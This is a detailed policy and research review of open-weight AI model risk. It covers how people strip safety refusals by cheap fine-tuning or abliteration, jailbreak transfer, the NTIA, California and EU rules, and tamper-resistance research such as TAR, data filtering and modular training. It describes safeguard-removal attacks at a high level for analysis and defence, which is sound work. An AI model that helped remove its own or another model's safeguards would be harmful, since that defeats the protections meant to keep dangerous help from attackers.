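The policy itself also affects what attackers can get elsewhere. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions may push people toward foreign providers and unmonitored copies, reducing what authorities can see without a proportional reduction in risk. His evidence includes the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips and a survey in which 69 percent of organizations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people get round restrictions when they want the technology for ordinary purposes. It is less informative about whether an attacker could find an equally capable model after a restriction, which would depend on whether anyone abroad was still releasing one.

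### Permanence and the burden of proof

An accurate estimate of marginal risk can become outdated. People may later find better ways to fine-tune the model or connect it to other software, and a defence that the estimate relied on may lapse. If a hosted and an open release have the same expected risk and the estimates are equally uncertain, the hosted one is the safer choice, because its developer can reverse it.

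Kapoor and colleagues list irreversibility among the defining properties of open models, but they don't weigh it separately in their six steps. A defender of openness could reply that the benefits of a release are permanent too, and that an old model becomes less of a threat as defences improve. The second point is plausible for phishing or software flaws, where defenders can adapt quickly and use the same models, but less so for a pandemic, where one successful attack could do enormous harm before anyone adapted.

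The underlying disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is poor. Bommasani and colleagues want proof of marginal risk before governments restrict open models, because restrictions are certain to harm competition, research and transparency. Özcan and colleagues want credible evidence that developers can control the risks before they release the most advanced models, because nobody can take the models back. They add that the lack of any catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. Both positions are reasonable given how little is known, and neither follows from the experiments. The choice between them depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, so the burden of proof need not be the same for every threat or model.

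A lack of evidence of risk from weak models is a particularly poor guide to the risk from strong ones. Mouton and colleagues found that models from the summer of 2023 did not improve attack plans, but that finding gave no reason to expect the same of later models. The 2025 trial's results will also become outdated as models improve. The first premise may stay true from one generation of models to the next while the second changes.

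If open models follow hosted ones by some months, one way to prepare is to test the best hosted models with their safeguards switched off. This gives researchers an early indication of what people will soon be able to download. The trial by Hong and colleagues was partly a test of this kind, but its eight weeks of laboratory work and several months of analysis took up much of the lead time. Some developers have begun to run a faster version on their own open models by fine-tuning them for harmful uses before release.

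## Rules written in 2024 and 2025

The officials and legislators who wrote rules for open models in 2024 and 2025 accepted that people with the weights could remove a model's safeguards, but they disagreed about how to respond. The US Commerce Department advised the government to collect evidence and hold off on restrictions. California's legislature passed a bill that would have kept the original developer responsible for most modified copies of its model, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union exempted all but the most powerful open models from some duties.

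### What NTIA made of the experiments

President Biden had directed the Commerce Department, by executive order, to report on open weights. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* at the end of July 2024, drawing on 332 public comments.

NTIA's request for comment in February cited none of the fine-tuning papers, but the *Public Safety* chapter of its report five months later cited two. The chapter cited *BadLlama* for the statement that removing Llama 2-Chat 13B's safety features costs less than $200, and Zhan and colleagues' work on GPT-4 to show that people can also bypass the safeguards of hosted models by fine-tuning them. Unlike the executive order, the report has a documented link to the fine-tuning experiments, but its footnotes don't show that the papers changed its conclusion.

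NTIA treated open models as more exposed than hosted ones. It accepted that users can jailbreak a hosted model or fine-tune away its refusals, but wrote that the provider can respond by screening the data users send and adding safety examples during fine-tuning. Neither works reliably once people have the weights. NTIA's view fits the evidence better than the Stanford brief's claim that removing safeguards was just as easy with closed models. Still, the provider's remedies were only partial, as Qi and colleagues had found when they mixed safe examples with harmful ones.

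NTIA also repeated the argument that open models help attackers find weaknesses in closed ones. In a footnote based on the 2023 report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, it said that a method for jailbreaking Llama 2 also works on GPT-4 and Claude. The results from Zou and colleagues don't quite support this, since the strings they tried on hosted models came from open models other than Llama 2 and hardly ever worked on Claude 2.

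NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. Earlier in the same chapter, citing RAND's study of attack planning, it had called this comparison unclear, which was a more accurate description of what such a small study showed. NTIA accepted that people could remove safeguards, but it did not find that the resulting models would give dangerous help that people couldn't get elsewhere, and a case for restriction needs both premises.

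### Why NTIA chose monitoring

NTIA used a strict definition of marginal risk. According to NTIA's *Background* chapter, a risk counts only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are not.
- It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models or from other technology, such as search engines.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the open models that people can already download.

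The last condition is sensible for an agency considering restrictions on new models, since the agency cannot recall old ones. But it lets the baseline rise with every release. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it wrote that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe. It also conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had released the dangerous model.

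NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter compared three courses of action. One was for the government to restrict the release of some weights, through measures such as bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release. This might keep dangerous models from criminals and hostile states, but it would also slow safety research, could push investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing similar models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers the publication of weights. A restriction on large models would also not stop people from making abusive sexual images, which they were already doing with open models well below the size that the executive order covered.

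Another option was to accept open release or promote it through subsidies or government purchasing. This would burden developers least and help small businesses and academic researchers, but it would leave the government poorly prepared to understand or respond to new risks.

NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for particular risks, and restrict weights or take other measures if a risk crossed its threshold. It reasoned that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and that banning releases at that point would make it harder to find out. NTIA's 30 July fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) described the advice as monitoring for risks without restricting the weights of currently available systems.

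This plan depends on detecting a danger before it reaches an open model. NTIA therefore wanted the government to measure what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models catching up. It recommended auditing the most capable closed models to get an early indication of what people would later be able to download.

In an appendix, NTIA gave an example of how the monitoring might work, but warned that it was only a template. It was based on both how much education someone would need to make a weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials were to get. If a person with a specialized master's degree could do it using materials from a supplier under no legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it took a specialized doctorate, the suggested response was to restrict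 only the materials. Another possible response was tighter security on fine-tuning services for hosted models, the kind of service that Zhan and colleagues had exploited.

The template suggests that evaluators start by red-teaming the best open and closed models, but it does not include a step for removing an open model's refusals first. Testers would have had good reason to remove them, because NTIA had adopted the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which covers dangerous models even if they have safeguards. Someone who followed the template literally could still have tested an open model with its refusals intact, which no determined attacker would use.

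The plan also required abilities that the government did not have. NTIA acknowledged that it could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. It set no thresholds, and said only that the government should consider intervening when marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. Less than six months after the report came out, President Trump rescinded the order that had commissioned it. The government could follow NTIA's advice to wait without doing anything, but it needed staff and money to monitor the risks.

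### California's SB 1047 and modified copies

While NTIA was collecting comments, California's legislature was working on SB 1047, a bill that would have put immediate duties on developers. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it in February 2024, and both houses had passed the final version by 29 August.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The AI Alliance, a coalition launched by IBM and Meta, said in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that no open model of that size existed. Like the executive order's reporting rule, the bill would not have applied to any of the open models in the 2023 experiments.

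A developer of a covered model would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from weapons, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or something comparably serious. It could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm. Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered after training.

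The bill defined changes after training to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". It required developers to write a safety plan before training began, detailing how they would test for the risks of such changes. A company could not have met this requirement by showing that its model refused dangerous requests on the day of release.

A developer's duties passed to someone else only if that person fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. *BadLlama* had a budget of $200, so the original developer would have remained responsible after any safeguard removal like those of 2023.

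The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (June 2024) pointed out that a developer would have to guarantee that a model would stay safe after fine-tuning with nearly a third as much computing power as its original training had used. "It is not clear that this is possible," the analysis concluded. It compared the 13 trillion tokens reportedly used to train GPT-4 with the roughly 200,000 that, according to OpenAI, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour, a ratio of 65 million to one.

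This is close to what the fine-tuning papers found, but the committee's staff inferred it from leaked figures and OpenAI's instructions to customers, without relying on the experiments. The remedy was to let a state body revise the threshold from 2027 as evidence accumulated.

The final bill also seems to have contained a drafting error. A copy fine-tuned with less than the threshold amount of computing counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which, read literally, excluded a copy fine-tuned for $200. The June version had no such condition, and the legislature probably did not intend this result. An abliterated copy would still have counted, because the bill defined fine-tuning as training on additional data and abliteration involves no such training. The developer's duty to test for safeguard removal applied either way, but a court might have had to decide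 whether a cheaply fine-tuned copy was a derivative.

The legislature also wrote a version of marginal risk into the bill. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources. But those sources excluded other covered models and their derivatives, so a company could not defend a release by pointing to a rival's equally large model. This exclusion avoids part of the problem with NTIA's rising baseline, though smaller open models would still have raised the baseline.

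### The shutdown duty

SB 1047 required developers to be able to perform a "full shutdown", and opponents feared that this would make open release impossible, because a developer cannot switch off a model on someone else's computer. The version that went to the Assembly committee in June tried to address this by excluding models used under certain kinds of licence. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions hard to interpret and insufficient.

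The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection narrowed the shutdown duty to derivatives under the developer's control, and the final text put the same limit on the covered model itself. A developer had to be able to stop training and turn off its own copies, but not anyone else's. The committee assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

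This answered the objection about shutdown, but it meant the duty did not cover the copies that worried critics of open release. If a company published its weights and then found that people were using them to plan an attack, it could have shut down its own service and left every downloaded copy running.

### Whether developers should answer for strangers' changes

The harder objection was about a developer's responsibility for what other people did to its model. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that Meta probably could not stop people from fine-tuning away the refusals in downloaded copies. If Meta had to vouch for those copies too, it might be able to comply only by keeping the weights private.

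Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made a similar argument in an August letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. She expected developers to stop releasing open models if the law made them liable for other people's misuse, which would hurt the smaller companies that relied on those models. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which support open AI, told Wiener that they shared the goal of responsible development but that the bill needed changes to avoid harming the open-source community. The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm.

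Some of the bill's early wording was harder on developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that a model would have a "hazardous capability" even if the capability appeared only after fine-tuning. The full clause referred to changes made by outside experts trying to demonstrate the danger. The AI Alliance objected to this wording and to a rule requiring developers to determine before training whether their model qualified for an exemption from most of the bill. The Assembly committee removed both the exemption and the clause. The later requirement to test for changes after training served much of the same purpose as the clause, although the bill also let developers take safeguards into account "as appropriate".

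Wiener replied, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, that developers would not be liable for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned, and he promised amendments to make this clear. Under the final bill, a company that spent more than $10 million adapting a model would have taken responsibility for it, but someone who removed the refusals in an afternoon would not have. Wiener's assurance, which was limited to significant fine-tuning, therefore did not cover the case familiar from the experiments.

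Amendments also softened the standard of care. The June version required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a dangerous model, while the final version required it to take "reasonable care". The quality of its safety plan, compared with those of similar developers, would be relevant evidence. A developer could not be fined simply because someone had altered its model. The attorney general could seek the largest penalties only for a violation that caused death, injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum for a first violation of this kind was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

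As opponents of SB 1047 said, a developer cannot control what people do with downloaded weights, but it can often foresee what they will do. After 2023, any developer of an open model could expect someone to remove the model's refusals, and could test what the model would do without them. SB 1047 would have left room to publish the model if it still could not give serious help with a catastrophe. Otherwise, the bill would probably have prevented publication, and some of its supporters thought it should.

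The objection is stronger when someone adds a new ability instead of removing a refusal. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that, less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model of DNA, people had fine-tuned it on data about a group of viruses that infect humans. A developer can anticipate that people will retrain its model but can't easily test every dataset they might use.

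### The veto, and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

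These reasons concern which models the law should cover, not who should be responsible for a modified copy. The open-source campaign may have influenced Newsom, but his stated reasons don't show that it did. Good evidence supported his point about size. NTIA had noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 70B on several tests, although only the larger model had enough parameters to meet the executive order's definition.

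Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of its duties applied only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom was evidently willing to accept a size threshold, at least in a law that required much less of developers.

SB 53 mainly requires transparency. A large developer has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report when it deploys a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. The law does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits, and it does not forbid releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

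SB 53 also has no rule about derivative models and no threshold at which responsibility passes to someone who modifies the model. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify, so publishing weights brings the same reporting duties as launching a hosted service. But the developer decides how to test for catastrophic risks, and the law does not require it to assume that someone will remove the model's refusals. If the developer's published plan promises tests that make this assumption, the state can penalize it for failing to run them. If the plan omits them, SB 53 does little more than let the public notice and criticize the gap.

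### The European Union's limit on its open-source exemption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It exempts some developers of open models from preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free licence that lets people use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

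The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most capable models that could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can designate others. Meta has said that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released openly in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below California's.

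Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they publish the weights. The Act's preamble lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that affect such risks. Laws rarely cite research, so this phrase is not evidence that European legislators relied on the fine-tuning papers.

The preamble also reflects the permanence of a release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached or will reach the threshold. According to the preamble, early notice is especially useful when the developer plans to release the model openly, because safety measures may be harder to apply afterwards.

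Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign its safety chapter promise to make their safeguards robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks, taking into account how they release the model. They may release it only if they judge the remaining risks acceptable.

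A provider can combine a hosted model's refusals with filters and restrictions on fine-tuning. For an open model with dangerous abilities, refusal training alone would not meet this standard, because it costs so little to remove. The developer would have to show that the model was acceptably safe without its refusals, find a more durable safeguard or keep the weights private. But the Code does not define how robust safeguards must be, and signatories set their own levels of acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's review.

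The Code also includes a version of the marginal-risk argument. It does not require signatories to protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one people can already download. As in NTIA's test, each more capable open release lowers the protection that other models must have.

Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed, but Meta, whose open models had been used in most of the 2023 experiments, refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

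Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person or company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Llama 2 13B, that would be about 123,000 GPU-hours, while Gade and colleagues had a budget for at most 133 when they removed its refusals. The European and Californian thresholds are similar, and neither would make a person who cheaply strips a model's safeguards responsible as its developer. Other laws, including criminal law, could still apply to what that person does with the copy.

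The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

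These powers are much more useful against a hosted model than an open one, since a recall order can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. For open models, the threat of a fine mainly has to make developers test for safeguard removal before release, while they can still decide not to publish.

### The rules compared

| | Who is responsible after modification | Whether safeguards count as removed when risk is assessed | What triggers action |
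|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA's advice (2024) | Assigns no responsibility | Yes in the definition of a dual-use model; not specified in the sample monitoring plan | Thresholds for each risk, which NTIA left the government to set |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | The original developer, unless someone fine-tunes with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | Developers had to test for the effects of removal, but could take safeguards into account "as appropriate" | Duties: training above 10^26 operations and $100 million. Ban on release: unreasonable risk of critical harm |
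| SB 53 (2025) | No separate rule for modified copies | Left to the developer's published plan | Duties: training above 10^26 operations, with most limited to developers with over $500 million in revenue. Penalties: failure to publish, report or follow the plan |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The original provider, unless the modifier uses more than a third of the original computing power | Signatories must consider fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, given how they release the model | Duties: training above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission. Enforcement: a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk |

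## Safeguards built to survive release, and tests that assume they will not

SB 1047 would have required developers to plan for people who modify their models, and signatories of the European Code of Practice promise to do so. Developers can prepare in two technical ways. They can try to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which survive fine-tuning. They can also assume their safeguards will fail and use worst-case fine-tuning, which means making the model as dangerous as an attacker could and deciding whether to release it based on the result.

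Tamper resistance has improved most where researchers kept dangerous knowledge out of a model instead of training the model to withhold it. Worst-case fine-tuning, in which a developer tests a model by deliberately training it to be harmful, remains rare. In March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

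### Training a model against its attackers

Ordinary refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, which is one reason it is so easy to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed TAR (tampering attack resistance), a method meant to create a deeper safeguard that someone with the weights could not remove with a reasonable amount of computing. It was not designed to stop an attacker with enough computing power for a large fraction of the original pretraining, since that person could train a model without safeguards anyway.

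They used TAR mainly to restrict hazardous knowledge, which they measured with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not hazardous itself. Each has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25 percent.

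TAR has two stages. In the first, the researchers disrupt the model's internal activity on hazardous text until the model scores close to chance. Fine-tuning can quickly undo this, so the second stage trains the model against such attacks. A program fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 steps (a step is one update of the weights), measures how much knowledge came back, and adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack would recover less. It does this 750 times with different attacks. Throughout, the training objective also penalizes changes in how the model handles ordinary text, but the researchers gave resistance to attack three or four times as much weight.

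Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 70.5 percent on the biosecurity questions without the safeguard and 28.1 percent with it. Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the safeguarded model with 26 kinds of fine-tuning, and its average score rose only to 35.2 percent. Four other methods of unlearning, or erasing knowledge from a model, resisted the same attacks far less well, with average scores between 61.3 and 66 percent. Two came from earlier research, and Tamirisa and colleagues designed the other two for comparison.

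TAR lowered accuracy on exam questions outside the restricted subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping restricted knowledge suppressed. After fine-tuning attacks, a model with TAR answered 63.9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 percent for the same model with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that resistance varied when attackers used techniques that need little compute, such as LoRA, which Lermen and colleagues had used on Llama 2-Chat in 2023.

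### Durability that depended on the test

In December 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR along with RepNoise, a method intended to make refusals survive fine-tuning. Four of the researchers had fine-tuned away Llama 2-Chat's refusals in 2023. They tested each method only against the kinds of attack it was claimed to withstand.

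The simplest change Qi and colleagues made was to run the same attack more than once. Fine-tuning results vary by chance, for instance with the order of the training examples. The original RepNoise tests had fixed that order, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the most harmful result at two of the settings was about as harmful as that of an unprotected model. They did the same with three of TAR's own test attacks. The TAR paper had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45 percent. In the repeated runs, the highest score for each attack exceeded 60 percent, close to the unprotected model's score.

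These results are consistent with the original numbers, which fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed. They show that one run, or an average of several, is the wrong measure of a safeguard against a determined attacker, who can try repeatedly and keep the best model. If an attack works one time in five, five independent attempts have about a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

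Other small changes also mattered. A widely used fine-tuning program broke both safeguards more reliably than the programs their inventors had written. With TAR, the attacker's first few updates were so large that they seem to have damaged the model, but a routine adjustment to the training schedule prevented this. Fine-tuning on ordinary biology text also recovered much of the restricted knowledge. An early version of the TAR model still had some of this knowledge, as its biosecurity score rose from about 25 percent to more than 45 percent when the researchers asked the same questions in a chat format and read its full answers.

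Tamirisa and colleagues had meanwhile found that biology material had contaminated part of TAR's training data, and released a corrected model without the chat-format weakness. But it often produced nonsense when asked harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8 percent on a test of school-level mathematics, compared with 74.4 percent for the original Llama 3 8B. It also answered harmful requests of other kinds more often, at a rate of 18.8 percent on one test, up from 4.3 percent. The 10.6-point drop they had reported reflected only part of the damage.

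According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper originally claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. A revised version claims resistance to hundreds. The revision cites their study and acknowledges discussions with several of them, but does not explain the change.

Qi and colleagues compared tamper resistance to burglar-proof safes rather than concluding that it was hopeless. Laboratories certify these safes against particular tools for a particular time, such as common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Similarly, a developer could claim that a safeguard resists certain modifications up to a certain cost. Even a weak safeguard would be useful if it stopped a company from accidentally removing a model's refusals while adapting it for customer service, but it would be a poor reason to publish a model that could help someone make a weapon.

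### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR is meant to suppress knowledge a model already has. An alternative is to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data and then trained models from scratch. The researchers worked mainly at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

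The researchers began with 24,453 documents related to biological threats and used a language model to list the key terms in them. A program then searched the training data for those terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90 percent of the total. In the fuller version of the filter, a small model trained on examples labelled by experts classified the remaining documents to determine which to remove. A stricter version removed them all, including a good deal of harmless science.

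The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, or about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models had little knowledge of the filtered subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training withstood. By comparison, 100 examples were enough to remove refusals in 2023. An attacker with a filtered model has to supply the missing knowledge, rather than just remove the refusals that block access to it.

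Still, 300 million tokens is less than 0.06 percent of the 550 billion the models were trained on. Casper and colleagues, whose lead authors also led the filtering study, note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding enough suitable text might be harder than paying for the computing, but they say it is unclear how much of a barrier that would be.

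Attackers can also exploit a filtered model without fine-tuning it. The model learns to read and reason from all its training text, so it can still make sense of a paper on a subject it was never taught. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use dangerous information when someone included it in the prompt, which a search tool might also do automatically. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it handles harmful material, gave some protection, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied it with documents.

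How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. An attacker who already has the right documents may only need help understanding them, which a filtered model could provide. The model may be less useful to an attacker who doesn't know what to look for, because it lacks that knowledge too. Experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues think the same could be true of language models, but they knew of no direct test on large ones.

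O'Brien and colleagues' models were also small, and were not meant to compete with the best models of that size. The researchers stopped improving the unfiltered model once it answered half the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly, and used the rest of their computing budget to study filtering. A larger model might piece together more from the text that remains after filtering. Casper and colleagues report that one form of filtering did not work when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. They suspect that success depends on details of the method, which developers seldom publish.

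### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good uses for it. Vaccine researchers may want the same virology that a model developer wants to keep from everyone else. Training a separate model for each kind of user would solve this but would be extremely expensive.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get several such models from one training run. Most of the researchers worked at AE Studio, a technology company, and two worked at Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of a model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the general weights do so only part of the time, so much of the specialized knowledge collects in the module. The developer can later delete the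 module for most users and keep it for approved ones.

Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data. Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicted text on a subject by the share of a normal training run needed to do equally well. In an experiment with children's stories, a model with its module for alien encounters switched on scored 99 percent on that topic. With the module for another topic deleted, the figure for that topic was only 61 percent, compared with 65 percent for a model trained on filtered data. The figures don't fall to zero because a model that can write stories at all can partly predict stories on an unfamiliar subject.

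They then trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text and four specialized subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. One training run yielded 16 possible combinations of modules, whereas data filtering would need a separate run for each combination. A simpler method, which trains on filtered data and adds each subject back with LoRA, did about as well on single subjects but worse when the researchers combined subjects.

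GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when the training data was only partly labelled. Roland and colleagues left half the data unlabelled, so that a filter would miss much of the sensitive text. The filtered model then did as well on the forbidden subjects as 85 percent of a normal training run, compared with 60 percent for GRAM. Once a module had begun to specialize, it apparently absorbed much of the unlabelled text on its subject too. Real training data is never perfectly labelled, so this result may matter more than those under ideal conditions.

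Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens to see whether an attacker could restore the removed knowledge. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, while a standard unlearning method lost most of its effect. They described the test as simulating a limited adversary and expected a stronger one to recover some of the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 600 times as many tokens in their attack, so their filtering results are much stronger evidence of durability.

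Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights. It could then offer the full version to vetted laboratories through its own service. In July 2026, Anthropic cited this approach among the methods that might make open models safer.

This is a long way from practical use. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters. The gap between models with and without a module widened with size, but Roland and colleagues caution that this is relative to a normal model of the same size. Larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that the researchers measured only how well models predicted text, not what they could help someone do. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the further training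 that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Some dangerous knowledge may also be impossible to separate from useful knowledge, which is a problem for filtering too.

| | TAR | Data filtering | Modular training (GRAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Trains a finished model to resist simulated attacks | Removes sensitive text before pretraining | Collects sensitive knowledge in parts that the developer can delete |
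| Largest model in the study | 8 billion parameters | 6.9 billion | 5 billion |
| Fine-tuning it resisted, according to its developers | Hundreds of steps | Up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | About 0.5 million tokens |
| Main cost | Loss of general ability | Under 1 percent more computing, and the loss of some harmless text | A more complicated training process |
| Main known weakness | Repeated or slightly altered attacks | Information supplied in the prompt | Knowledge that overlaps with other subjects |

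### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Worst-case fine-tuning assumes that a model's safeguards will not last. Before release, a developer fine-tunes its own model for harmful tasks and measures what it can then do. If this version adds little to what an attacker can already do, the ease of removing the model's refusals is much less worrying. A good test of this kind would show how much the model helps an attacker, which the 2023 experiments barely examined.

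Few developers seem to have run such tests before August 2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that open-model developers were comprehensively testing for the risks of safeguard removal. Meta generally did not publish numerical estimates of dangerous abilities for its Llama models. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework.

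OpenAI took a different course with gpt-oss, postponing its release in July 2025 for more safety testing and publishing the weights in August. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than other existing models, open or closed, and went ahead with the release. OpenAI's paper on the test, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), cites TAR and the study by Qi and colleagues, so the company's researchers knew about the attempts to build lasting safeguards and the doubts about them.

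OpenAI's reasoning is a form of the marginal-risk argument. OpenAI examined something close to the version that a determined attacker would use, which Meta's red-teamers did not do with Llama 2-Chat. After the release, people published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed. This does not count against OpenAI's decision, which assumed that people would do it, though it would have embarrassed a company that had relied on the refusals.

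Comparing gpt-oss with other open models shows what it adds for someone who wants to work in private on their own computer. The comparison with closed models shows whether it exceeds what companies already offer through their hosted services. A finding that it does not is reassuring only if attackers can get past those services' safeguards.

Neither comparison shows that a model is safe in absolute terms. "Not substantially" more dangerous allows for a small increase in risk, which OpenAI judged acceptable for a release it could not reverse. By the time Casper and colleagues published their review, people were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month.

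### The developer as judge

Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI's approach might seem sensible, but objected that the company had used its own framework and decided without external oversight. Outside experts can criticize a company's methods, but the company chooses which tasks to test, how much added risk to accept and whether to follow the experts' advice. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome.

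That interest matters because a weak attack makes a model look safer. In early tests of TAR, researchers who ran an attack only once underestimated what it could do. A developer that fine-tunes its model unskilfully, or stops too soon, will also underestimate the danger, because an attacker with better methods may achieve more than its test did. Independent testers would be most useful before release, when they could try stronger attacks and the developer could still change its mind.

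OpenAI partly answers this objection by having described its test publicly and released gpt-oss, which anyone can now fine-tune to check its conclusion. Outsiders can't check a company's claims about a hosted model so thoroughly. But nobody can recall the weights if outsiders find that OpenAI was wrong.

Özcan and colleagues also called OpenAI's standard "a moving target" because its baseline rises with each release, as NTIA's baseline did. They wanted shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They suggested that developers might eventually give the weights of the most powerful models only to verified users.

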